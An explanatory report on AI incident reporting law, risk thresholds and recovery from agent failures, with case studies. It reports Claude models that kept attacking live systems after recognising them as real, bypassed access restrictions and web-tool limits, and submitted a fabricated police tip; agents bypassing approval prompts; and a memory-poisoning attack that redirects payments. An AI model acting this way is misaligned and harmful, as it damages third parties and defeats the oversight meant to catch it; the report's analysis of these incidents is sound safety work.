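The single-incident test alone can decide whether harm meets SB 53's threshold. For example, an unsupervised AI agent could cheat 10 million people out of $200 each over two years. That crime is on California's list, and the $2 billion total is twice the threshold. But SB 53 doesn't specify whether the campaign counts as one incident or as 10 million separate incidents of $200 each, which would all fall below the threshold.

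One test in the AI Act depends on the spread of harm instead of its size. A "widespread infringement" is a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests across several member states, and a provider must report one within two days. A hiring system that illegally rejected older applicants in three countries could meet this test without injuring anyone.

### How records grade severity

California and New York law classify incidents only as critical or not critical. Both states' reporting forms must have space for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Neither law requires developers to report the number of victims, the size of the loss or the time it took to restore service. The European code requires more detail, including the harm caused, a timeline and the corrective action. It also requires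 updates every four weeks until the incident is over and a final report within 60 days after that. These reports could provide data on both severity and recovery time.

The EU's reporting deadlines work as a rough severity scale. Disruption of critical infrastructure must be reported within two days. A serious cybersecurity breach must be reported within five days under the code, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and a death within ten days under Article 73. This order makes sense as a ranking of urgency, because a power failure may still be spreading when it is reported. It is an odd ranking of harm, though, and it does not rank a thousand deaths above one.

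*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* compares the Act's terms with those of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD has an additional category above "serious AI incident" called "AI disaster", which disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope with its own resources. By this standard, the same failure could be a disaster in a town with one hospital and a serious incident in a city with ten. This is the only one of these definitions that depends on a community's capacity to absorb harm.

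The best-known public record is the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection built mostly from news reports. It had more than 1,200 entries by October 2025, 279 of them added that year. An entry can cover a single harm or a news story that combines many, so the number of entries doesn't show how many harmful events occurred or how severe they were.

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, used this database to study how harm comes about. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms from more than 200 incidents that CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Hoffmann works, had already classified, and then checked them against a random sample of 200. Three are intentional: people build a system to do harm, misuse one built for something else, or attack one so that it misbehaves. In the other three, which are unintentional, the AI makes an error, the people supervising it fail to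 catch a problem, or the system does its job but causes harm in the setting where it is used, which Hoffmann calls integration harm.

The three routes to catastrophe in California's law cover misuse and loss of control fairly well, but they do not obviously cover integration harm, which might include the chatbot with slightly reassuring answers.

Hoffmann also found that harm so far has been only weakly related to the AI's capability. Many incidents involved single-purpose systems that would never reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. This finding is a good argument for regulating small systems too, but it is weak evidence about catastrophes. Most of the record dates from before AI could carry out a serious cyberattack unaided, so it can't show how much capability matters for such attacks.

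### Why the record cannot reveal the tail

Hoffmann warns that the database reflects what journalists choose to cover, which favours striking events and subjects already in the news. Victims, such as a company that loses a lot of money to an AI failure, may also prefer to keep quiet. Either bias can ruin an estimate of how likely extreme harms are.

Suppose AI causes 10,000 losses of about $10,000 each in a year, and losses ten times as large are a tenth as common. One possible record comes from journalists, who cover 1% of the $10,000 losses, 5% of the $100,000 losses and 25% of the $1 million losses. Another comes from victims, who disclose 4%, 2% and 1% of the same losses. An analyst who sees only one of these records extrapolates from it to losses of $1 billion, California's threshold for a catastrophe.

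| Size of loss | True number a year | Record from journalists | Record from victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 400 |
| $100,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 20 |
| $1 million | 100 | 25 | 1 |
| $1 billion (extended) | 0.1 | 3 | 0.0001 |

The true rate of billion-dollar losses is one every ten years. An analyst would estimate three a year from the first record and one every 8,000 years from the second, and could not tell from either record alone whether the estimate was too high or too low. Correcting it requires knowing what share of losses goes unreported at each size, which a list of reported losses does not include.

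Official reports will only partly fill this gap. If an unsupervised model caused $900 million of damage in a cyberattack and hurt nobody, its developer would apparently not have to report it in California, because the loss is under $1 billion. But analysts most need data on losses of that size to estimate how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. The individual reports are also exempt from public records laws, though California will publish anonymised totals from January 2027 and New York from January 2028.

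A broader reporting system would also have to decide what to leave out. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine safety-critical industries, covers harms to safety and rights but excludes attacks that compromise the AI system itself. Slow harms may never enter any incident record, and even complete reporting would not include catastrophes that have not happened yet. Hoffmann's examples of slow harms are students' overreliance on AI and damage to human relationships from companion chatbots.

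### The argument over risk thresholds

A company has to decide what likelihood of catastrophe it will accept, even if the record can't show how likely one is. Other industries set a numerical limit. American aviation rules, for example, limit the probability of failures that prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour. At that rate, a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year would have about one such failure every 20 years. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines whether AI developers should adopt limits of this kind.

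SB 53 sets a threshold for severity but not for probability. It requires developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but it lets them choose those thresholds. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code of practice similarly lets each developer define and justify its own risk tiers. A company that accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe and one that accepts a 1 in a million chance might both comply.

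Koessler and colleagues argue that a fixed limit on risk would make a company's decisions consistent, so that it did not spend heavily on one danger while ignoring a larger one. The limit would also oblige the company to act on its own estimates, because a company that commits to a limit of 1 in 10,000 before the tests can't decide afterwards that 2 in 10,000 is fine.

But a company can still adjust its estimate. Suppose it estimates a 10% chance that a capable group attempts an attack with its model, a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds, and a 4% chance that a successful attack kills more than 50 people. The product is 2 in 10,000, twice the limit of 1 in 10,000. If the company lowers each figure by a third, to about 6.7%, 3.3% and 2.7%, the product falls to about 0.6 in 10,000, which is below the limit. None of the new figures looks dishonest, and nobody has the data to refute them. Koessler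 and colleagues list this temptation to estimate low among the main arguments against risk thresholds.

The legal deterrent is modest. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. The penalty for a large developer is at most $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company it could apply to.

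Honest estimates are also too imprecise for a strict limit. SaferAI's estimate for one kind of ransomware ranged from $9 million to $1.75 billion a year, so it couldn't show whether the risk exceeded a limit set between those figures. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that developers set a limit on risk, work out roughly which capabilities would exceed it, and base most decisions on those capabilities, which they can test. Moving from risk to capabilities is the weakest step because it requires the same uncertain estimate, but a company can at least make that estimate once, in public, before it has a finished model to sell.

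Thresholds for training computation are the easiest to check, but Koessler and colleagues would use them only as a first filter. They also go out of date. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The chairs who led drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that its rules would apply to 5 to 15 companies, but warned in 2025 that hundreds of models might pass that threshold within a few years. California requires a yearly review of its definition, starting by January 2027.

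### Acting on the worst case

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, law professor Tokson (2024) argues that governments should choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome, a rule called maximin, when a new technology creates a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe that nobody can quantify. Tokson argues that governments already act on such risks in climate policy and pandemic planning.

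Suppose a government has to decide whether to allow an AI system that designs drugs. If it allows the system, the worst outcome is that terrorists use it to make a pathogen that kills a million people. If it bans the system, the worst outcome is that 50,000 patients die waiting for new treatments. Under maximin, the government chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so it bans the system without having to estimate how likely the attack is. But it would also ban the system if the attack had a one in a billion chance and the 50,000 deaths were almost certain.

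The best-known objection to maximin, associated with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is that every policy has some terrible possible outcome, including the cautious ones. An official might point out that a natural pandemic could kill 5 million people whom the banned system would have saved. The ban now has the worse worst case, so maximin favours allowing the system, although nobody has learned anything new about it. An official with enough imagination could connect either choice to human extinction, and the rule would then give no answer. Kaplan and Garrick made a similar point about the alternatives to reactors.

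One reply is to count only realistic outcomes. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, building on John Rawls, argued in 2006 that maximin is reasonable if the outcomes are realistic and three other conditions hold: there are no reliable probabilities, the decision-makers care little about gains beyond what the cautious policy secures, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. Deciding which outcomes are realistic requires a rough judgment of probability, which maximin was supposed to avoid, but this is still much easier than estimating a precise figure. The condition about gains is harder to meet for AI. Decision-makers might care little about getting a slightly better chatbot, but they would care about a system that could cure a common cancer.

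Tokson responds to critics who say that no one can even roughly estimate the probability of the most extreme case, human extinction caused by AI, by breaking it into parts that have precedents. Machines already outperform people at some tasks, AI systems have already pursued goals their designers did not intend, and more capable species have driven others extinct. An analyst can estimate the probability of each part and multiply the results. But the precedents are compatible with very different estimates. One reader might put the three parts at 50%, 40% and 50%, which gives 10%, and another might put each at 10%, which gives 0.1%. Both figures may be "nontrivial" for extinction, so either supports some precaution, but the range is too wide to justify any particular level of it.

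Another reply is that a government can lift a ban next year, whereas nobody can reverse a catastrophe. This is a good reason to prefer delay when little depends on speed. It's a weaker reason when people are dying during the delay, because those deaths are irreversible too.

The objection is also much weaker against mild measures. Banning a medical AI system might lead to a disaster, but it is hard to see how requiring its developer to report accidents within 72 hours would. The European code applies precaution in this limited way. Where the scientific data do not allow a complete assessment, its signatories agree to consider current trends in adoption and development when they identify risks. A developer whose model cannot yet run a cyberattack alone would therefore have to consider whether a later model could, but this principle alone would not stop the developer from releasing the current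 model.

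## Undoing the damage done by AI agents

*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) opens with the case of a user who asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line AI agent, to set up the files for a new project. When a software package installation got stuck, the user clicked "allow always". The agent then ran a command that deletes folders and their contents, and the user watched it go through their home folders. Such losses are far too small for the laws on catastrophic risk, but users' reports of them are some of the best public evidence on how well people can undo what an agent has done.

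Recovery has four stages. Somebody has to notice the damage, stop the agent, restore the files or other state it changed, and offset whatever it did outside the system. The Gemini user noticed immediately because the deletion happened on screen. Stopping the agent was the problem. The tool asks for permission so that a person can refuse a dangerous command, but the user had given up that chance with one click. Getting the files back then depended on whether the user had copies elsewhere. The deletion apparently had no effects outside the computer, so there was nothing to offset.

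Recovery can also fail at other stages. If an agent books the wrong flights for a hundred employees, stopping it is easy, but restoring its files won't cancel the bookings with the airline. If an agent swaps two figures in a spreadsheet, anyone can correct them in seconds, but nobody may notice the error for months.

People can't count on an agent to stop itself. In July 2026 Anthropic found three security tests in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models' instructions described the test as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. According to CyberScoop, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were live and kept attacking. Claude Mythos 5 also noticed signs of the open internet but concluded that it was still in a simulation, citing a system date in 2026 as proof. An unreleased model stopped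 once it concluded that its target was real.

### Rollback and compensation

Suppose an agent renews a customer's $50 software subscription. At 10:00 the system saves a checkpoint, a copy of the agent's files and working notes from which it can resume. Because the agent misread the price, it changes the price in the customer's file to $500 at 10:01, emails a receipt for $500 at 10:02, and charges the customer's card $500 at 10:03.

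Rollback returns the file and the agent's notes to their 10:00 versions, but it does not undo the email or the charge. More generally, Lonkar (2026) states in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* that rollback restores an agent's configuration but cannot undo irreversible actions in the outside world.

Rollback on its own can even add to the damage. The notes from 10:00 contain no record of a charge, so an agent that resumes from them may renew the subscription again. If it reads the price correctly this time, the customer will have paid $550. The payment company could prevent this by rejecting a second charge with the same reference number, but the first charge of $500 would still stand. Somebody has to know about that charge and refund the extra money.

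That requires compensation, and each outside effect needs its own.

| What the agent did | Rollback | Compensation | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited the customer's file | Restores the old version | Not needed | Other people's edits since 10:00 are lost |
| Emailed a receipt for $500 | No effect | A second email with the right price | The customer has already read the first one |
| Charged the card $500 | No effect | A refund of $450 | An overdraft fee, or a week without the money |

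The loss in the first row happens in practice. Hapuarachchi describes a user of the coding tool Aider who ran its undo command on a bad edit and also lost their own uncommitted changes (those not yet recorded in the project's history). A user of Kilo Code, another coding tool, had the opposite problem when its revert command undid the main agent's edits but left those of the sub-agents it had started.

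Database engineers have a standard way to organise compensation, called a saga. The programmer pairs every step *T* with a compensating step *C* in advance. If the third step fails, the program runs the earlier compensations in reverse order:

$$T_1 \rightarrow T_2 \rightarrow T_3 \text{ (fails)} \rightarrow C_2 \rightarrow C_1$$

If the bank had refused the charge at 10:03, the program would have sent a correction to the customer and then restored the file. The order matters when later steps depend on earlier ones. An agent that opened an account and moved money into it has to move the money out before it closes the account.

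A saga needs a compensation for every step, but some steps have none. If an agent emails a patient's medical records to a stranger, it can ask the stranger to delete them but can't make the stranger do it. Actions like this need safeguards beforehand. The system can ask a person to approve the email, hold it for ten minutes before sending it, or send it only after every other step has succeeded.

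Sometimes the best recovery is to finish the job another way. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (Bholani, 2026) describes a customer-service task in which the email service fails just after a refund has gone through. The refund is correct, so it should not be reversed. Bholani's system instead looks for another route to the goal and sends the confirmation by text message. If no route remains, it passes the problem to a language model, which can choose a more modest goal or escalate. The system gave the correct result in all 19 test scenarios. A conventional workflow with fallbacks written in advance failed silently in three of them, carrying on without an error message after several tools had failed at once.

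However, Bholani's system reacts to tool failures. In the subscription example, the email service and the payment company both worked, so there would have been no error message to start a recovery.

### Recovery in 50 agent systems

Hapuarachchi's November 2026 study looks at how well these mechanisms work for the people who use them. It covers 26 coding tools (such as GitHub's Copilot coding agent), 12 open-source systems that keep agents running over long periods, and 12 research prototypes. Hapuarachchi fixed the rules before collecting any data, then recorded the strongest public evidence for each of eight recovery mechanisms in each system. The evidence was graded on a five-step scale: nothing found, described in the documentation, demonstrated, measured in a test, or used in a real run. For real runs, Hapuarachchi also recorded whether the run recovered.

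Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each graded all 50 systems without seeing the other's grades, and they agreed on 298 of the 400 combinations of system and mechanism. AI agents then settled the disagreements by checking the rules and the saved sources. Hapuarachchi checked every final grade and outcome, but no second person checked them independently.

Of the 38 coding tools and long-running systems, 36 had at least one report of a recovery mechanism in real use. The study counts 128 such reports. The run recovered fully in 19 of them and partly in 54. Recovery failed in 45, and the outcome was unclear in 10.

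| Mechanism | What it does | Reports | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Let an interrupted run continue from a saved point | 27 | 1 |
| Activity logs | Show a person what the agent did | 25 | 7 |
| Human approval | Lets a person refuse or interrupt an action | 22 | 7 |
| Rollback | Undoes the agent's changes to its own files or state | 15 | 1 |
| Retries, sandboxes and automatic checks | Repeat a failed step, confine the agent, or test its work | 39 | 3 |
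| Compensation | Offsets effects outside the system | 0 | 0 |

Checkpoints and rollback, the two mechanisms designed to restore an earlier state, led to full recovery in only two of 42 reports. Checkpoints failed outright in 13 cases and worked partly in the other 13. Typically, a session resumed only after the user deleted a leftover file that marked it as still in use, or it resumed without its settings. Human approval failed in nine cases, in some because the agent bypassed the request for approval and in others because the user had approved too much, as with Gemini CLI.

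Activity logs have the best record, with no outright failures, but a person still has to read the log, work out what went wrong and make the repair. People who report having used a log probably already understand part of the problem, so the good record may partly reflect what counts as using one.

The study found no coding tool or long-running system that offers compensation for an agent's outside effects. Langflow and Letta come closest, but they only clean up their own records when a later step fails. The products in the study instead try to prevent harmful effects through approval and sandboxes, and restore local files when prevention fails. The user in the subscription example could still ask the agent to refund $450, but would have to know which charge was wrong and check that the refund arrived.

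Compensation is described for six of the 12 research prototypes and has been tested in three. The prototypes come with promises of 56 kinds of recovery, 12 of them backed by a formal definition or a proof, but the study found no report of anyone relying on these promises in real operation. Hapuarachchi co-authored one of the prototypes, which is designed to teach agents to compensate, and so has some stake in showing that products lack compensation. That finding is easy to check, though, because a single product with such a feature would refute it.

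### Why the counts are not failure rates

Hapuarachchi warns against reading one full recovery in 27 reports as a success rate of about 4%, because for 98 of the 128 results the evidence from users comes only from GitHub issues. These are public pages where people report problems with software, and people rarely open one to say that an undo worked.

Public reports can greatly overstate how often a feature fails. For example, users of a hypothetical tool resume a saved session a million times in a year, and one attempt in 1,000 fails. If 5% of the failures and one in 100,000 of the successes are reported publicly, there will be 50 reports of failure and about 10 of success. Failures would then make up 83% of the reports, even though the feature works 99.9% of the time.

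The study's rules probably skew the count in the same direction. They count a description of one lost session but exclude general statements of habit, such as "I resume sessions every day and it works". This is sensible, because a vague recommendation is poor evidence about any particular run. But satisfied users tend to write in generalities, while people with a problem to solve tend to give details.

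The study records one result for each combination of system and mechanism, so each of the 27 checkpoint reports covers a different system. A popular tool with a thousand complaints counts the same as an obscure one with a single complaint. Readers therefore can't tell from these numbers how many people lost work or which tool is safest.

Comparisons between mechanisms are a little more informative, but they have a similar weakness. Users may be quicker to complain about a broken undo command, which they were relying on, than about a log that told them nothing useful. The reports are good evidence that recovery fails in real work, and of how it fails. To measure how often it fails, a tool's maker would have to count every attempt to resume or undo and check whether the user then continued normally. Hapuarachchi finds that the projects behind these tools seldom publish measurements of recovery.

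### Recovery time, recovery point and recovery success

A maker who wanted to publish such figures would need at least three: recovery time, recovery point and recovery success. Recovery time is the width of the dip in a recovery curve. The recovery point is the moment to which the system can return, and work done after it is lost. Recovery success is the share of attempts that restore everything they should without causing new damage.

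Suppose an agent updates a company's sales records, and the system saves a checkpoint every half hour and keeps the latest three. At 14:50 the agent deletes a folder. An employee sees this at once and restores the 14:30 checkpoint by 15:00. The recovery time is 10 minutes, and the company loses 20 minutes of work.

Now suppose that at 14:10 the agent starts to enter prices in the wrong column, and nobody notices until 16:20. The system still has the checkpoints from 15:00, 15:30 and 16:00, but all three contain wrong prices. The last good one, from 14:00, is gone. Even if the system had kept it, the company would have lost more than two hours of work by going back to it, and much of that work was correct. Slow discovery therefore lengthens the recovery time and moves the recovery point further back, and by then the last good copy may no longer exist.

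The success rate of recovery matters because average recovery times often include only the recoveries that worked. If one tool restores files in 2 minutes but succeeds in only 60% of attempts, and another takes 10 minutes and succeeds in 95%, the first looks five times as fast. Suppose each failed attempt leads to 300 minutes of repair by hand. Recovery then takes an average of about 121 minutes with the first tool and 25 minutes with the second.

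An agent's effects outside the system need separate measures, because a perfect score for restoring files would not show how well those effects were undone. For wrong payments, an operator would want to know what share of the money came back, how long this took and how many customers never got a refund.

Researchers have done little to supply such figures. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works relevant to agents that keep memories, permissions and unfinished tasks from one session to the next. Of these, 269 cover retrieving this stored information and 200 cover writing it, but only 27 include any form of rollback. The survey covers only selected research, so the exact share, about 6%, means little, but the difference between 269 and 27 is too large to be an accident of selection.

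Even the 27 is too high as a measure of what an operator could use. Ding and colleagues point out that it combines three operations: restoring the agent's own memory, reversing a half-finished task, and undoing an effect in the outside world. They believe the last is the rarest, and it is the one the customer with the $500 charge needs.

The tests that researchers use to compare agents do not measure recovery. Ding and colleagues discuss AppWorld, where agents work with simulated apps and people, and τ-bench, where they serve simulated users under a company's rules. Both check whether the agent acted correctly, but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong action, so a mistake gets the same mark whether or not it is reversible. Their scores therefore don't give operators a recovery time, a recovery point or a success rate for outside effects.

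Tracing the effects of false information is hard when an agent has stored it and acted on it. Suppose an attacker plants a note in an agent's memory that a supplier's bank account has changed, and over three weeks the agent pays 12 invoices to the new account. Deleting the note is easy, but finding the 12 payments is much harder unless the agent recorded which note it relied on for each one. The false account number may also survive in a summary that the agent wrote before anyone deleted the note, and could lead to a thirteenth payment. Ding and colleagues therefore argue that an agent has to record which stored information it relies on when it acts, so that people can find the decisions they need to roll back.

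### A recovery time of six seconds

One study, *MTTR-A* (Barak Or, 2025), reports a recovery time for AI agents. It adapts mean time to recovery, a measure engineers use for servers, to groups of agents that keep running after their reasoning has gone off course.

The experiment ran a small simulated workflow 200 times. In each run, the system searched a collection of news articles and scored how well the best article matched the query. If the score was below 0.6, or occasionally at random, the system recorded a fault and chose one of four remedies.

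| Remedy | Runs | Median recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Try the tool again | 42 | 4.46 seconds |
| Make a new plan | 93 | 5.94 seconds |
| Roll back | 44 | 6.99 seconds |
| Ask a person for approval | 21 | 12.22 seconds |

The overall median was 6.21 seconds, and the average time between failures was 6.73 seconds. The paper combines them into a "normalized recovery ratio", which is meant to be close to 1 for a system that recovers quickly compared with how often it fails:

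$$\text{ratio} = 1 - \frac{\text{recovery time}}{\text{time between failures}} = 1 - \frac{6.21}{6.73} \approx 0.077$$

The arithmetic is right, but the interpretation is not. The paper concludes that the system was stable and spent about 8% of its runtime on correction. By its own definition, though, a ratio near zero is a sign of *unstable* recovery. The paper also gives the standard formula for the share of time that a system spends working, and it leads to a very different result:

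$$\text{uptime} = \frac{\text{time between failures}}{\text{time between failures} + \text{recovery time}} = \frac{6.73}{6.73 + 6.21} \approx 0.52$$

The system worked for 6.73 seconds, spent 6.21 seconds recovering, and then failed again. It spent about 48% of its runtime on correction, six times the paper's figure of 8%. To reach 8% with the same recovery time, it would have to work for about 71 seconds before each failure.

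The mistake is easier to understand because the paper correctly proves that the ratio is never higher than the uptime, and the two are nearly equal for a reliable system. With a recovery time of 5 seconds and 100 seconds between failures, the ratio is 0.95 and the uptime is 0.952. When recovery takes almost as long as the time between failures, the ratio is still a valid lower limit, but we can learn very little about the uptime from it.

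The real figure for this experiment could be even worse. The paper defines the time between failures as the time from one recovery to the next fault, but its step-by-step procedure estimates it from the intervals between faults. If those intervals include recovery, the system worked for only about half a second in every 6.73 seconds, and correction took up about 92% of the runtime. The paper gives the same spread, 2.14 seconds, for both recovery time and time between failures, as expected if recovery made up nearly all of each interval.

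The paper acknowledges that the delays were simulated, so on any reading these figures do not measure a working product. Few people could review an agent's mistake in 12 seconds. If each of the 21 human approvals had taken ten minutes, the median would still be 6.21 seconds, because those runs were already in the slower half, but the mean would rise from about 6.5 seconds to about 68. A median does not show how slow the slowest recoveries are, just as a percentile does not show how large the worst losses are.

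The study also leaves out two things that an operator would need. It does not test whether the system's answers were right after recovery, so it has no measure of recovery success. And although the paper lists detection as part of recovery time, its formal definition measures only from the moment the system detects a fault. This makes little difference in the simulation, because the fault is a low score that the system has just calculated. In a real incident, nearly all of the recovery time can pass before the system detects the fault, and the definition would exclude it.

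### A false police tip and 72 days of silence

On July 18, 2026, an automated test at Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, and the model filled in and submitted the page's tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), it wrote that it recalled seeing somebody "matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid forms.

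Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police on October 7. The false tip went unnoticed for 72 days and unreported for another nine. The 72 days (about 6.2 million seconds) were about a million times as long as the median recovery time in the simulation.

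Once the police knew about the tip, there was little left to do. They found it in the website's records and confirmed that it had gone to spam and never reached investigators (Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)). A faster rollback would have made no difference, because nearly all the recovery time was spent noticing the problem. Anthropic's message to the police was a simple form of compensation, because it let them disregard the false information.

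The company published the case on October 9 with several others. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups, in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to U.S. federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

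Anthropic judges that the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact". This seems fair for the police tip, since no detective acted on it, but it was a spam filter that stopped the tip, not the model or Anthropic's monitoring. If the tip had reached an investigator, it might have wasted hours or drawn attention to an innocent person, and Anthropic would not have known for ten weeks. Outsiders also cannot check much of the assessment, because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

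The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". They told reporters that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers". Their complaint is as much about recovery as the original mistake. Even a harmless false tip leaves a police department unsure what else is in its records, and it can't start checking until someone tells it about the problem.

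Detection had also been slow in the more serious break-ins during Anthropic's security tests. Two of the three organisations affected had not noticed the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them, CyberScoop reports. Anthropic had found the three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did in tests. In August, it discovered that this search had missed a set of transcripts, which included a fourth break-in from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, which left 9.2 million for a second look. At one minute each, reading them would take a person working 2,000 hours a year about 77 years, so Anthropic had Claude do it. This scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

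Anthropic published that result on September 9 and found the police tip 19 days later. The two findings are compatible because the company considers the tip much less severe than the break-ins. But a search for the worst incidents may miss smaller ones, and the January case had gone unnoticed for about seven months even though the evidence was in the company's own files. Businesses that run agents without saving complete transcripts would have nothing to search.

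Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour. It attributes most of the cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task, and it is changing the model's training to make this less likely. Turning off access immediately prevents new incidents in those tests and does not depend on the model's judgment. It does not help companies that use Claude Haiku 4.5 on live websites, which will have to find for themselves any false forms their agents submit.

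## When a whole fleet stops: Waymo in San Francisco, 2025 and 2026

Switching off an agent usually ends the damage it is doing, but a driverless car that stops in the middle of an intersection blocks the road until somebody moves it. On Saturday, December 20, 2025, robotaxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped in the road all over San Francisco after a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Fortune (2025) describes Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of the intersection.

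Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also request a "confirmation check" and wait for a remote worker to confirm that it can cross. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the requests came in faster than the staff could answer them, and the waiting cars made the traffic jams worse.

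### The evening of December 20

At first Waymo would not tell California's utilities commission, which regulates robotaxis, how many cars had stalled. It cited trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the commission that 829 of its cars drove in the blacked-out area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and, by the commission's definition, needed outside help.

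The figure of more than 1,500 is a count of stops, an average of nearly two per car, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transport agency SFCTA both reported it as a count of stalled cars. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that tow trucks or its own roadside crews retrieved cars 62 times.

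KQED also reports that Waymo employs 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or about one for every 43. Waymo has said only that requests that evening were markedly above normal, so outsiders cannot calculate how many each operator received.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's police, fire department and emergency managers, lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a third was in the way at the substation fire. One city transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

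Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times that evening and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line. The calls averaged five minutes, but one dispatcher stayed on for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Starting in July 2026, a state law requires companies to have a person answer such calls within 30 seconds, according to KQED.

Two other accounts help fill in the timeline. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) quotes text messages between the mayor and one of Waymo's chief executives, and Lightsource covers the public's complaints to the city.

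| Time | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 2:30 pm | The blackout spreads, and the first complaint about a stalled Waymo arrives | Lightsource |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts to recall some cars because its own buildings have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 pm | Requests begin to overwhelm the remote staff | Waymo |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo about a car blocking a fire truck | Mass Transit |
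| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of stalled cars than at any other time | SFMTA |
| 8:24 pm | Waymo's chief executive tells the mayor that all locations are clear | Mass Transit |
| Just after 10 pm | A resident files another complaint | Lightsource |
| Sunday, 7 pm | Waymo announces that rides will resume | Lightsource |

### Two recovery curves

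These times give one recovery curve for passengers and another for the streets. For passengers, service held up fairly well until about 5 pm, fell to zero at 5:55 and stayed there for about a day.

The curve for the streets dipped slightly in the afternoon, dropped steeply after 5 pm and probably reached its lowest point between 6 and 8 pm, when Waymo had already suspended rides. Suspending rides did not by itself clear the streets, because empty robotaxis could still block junctions, and the cars had to park or return to their depots through the same dark junctions. The curve then climbed, but no public record shows when it returned to normal. The 8:24 pm message apparently referred to the locations the city had reported, since the chief executive added that Waymo's teams were still finding new ones.

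The depth of the drop and the area lost are also unknown, because Waymo has not disclosed how long the stops lasted. The 1,500 or so stops that ended without a tow would add up to about 75 hours if they averaged three minutes, and about 750 hours if they averaged 30 minutes. Both totals are compatible with 96% of the stops ending on their own.

San Francisco wants to know the duration and location of every stop. Waymo gives detailed reports to the commission but claims confidentiality for them, so the city cannot see them. The city's own records are incomplete because its staff were dealing with 43% more emergency calls than usual and had little time to record which obstacles were robotaxis. Waymo knows of two occasions on which first responders had to move a car, while the city documented at least four.

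The record shows that Waymo was slow to react. Its buildings had lost power by 3 pm, yet it kept offering rides until 55 minutes after its cars' requests for help began to overwhelm its staff. The company has since added an automatic alert for a sudden rise in these requests, and it can now mark a whole district as blacked out so that cars there ask for help less often. The alert should help Waymo notice a failure sooner, and marking a district should make the drop shallower. Neither would help a dispatcher who can't get through on the hotline. The hotline had also failed on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers called it five times without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

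### Ten cars and a thousand

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was new and is now adapting them to its "current scale". The fleet had grown a great deal, as recall sizes roughly show, although recalls cover only the affected cars. Self Driving Cars 360 reports recalls of 444 Waymo cars in February 2024, 1,212 in May 2025 and 3,067 in late 2025.

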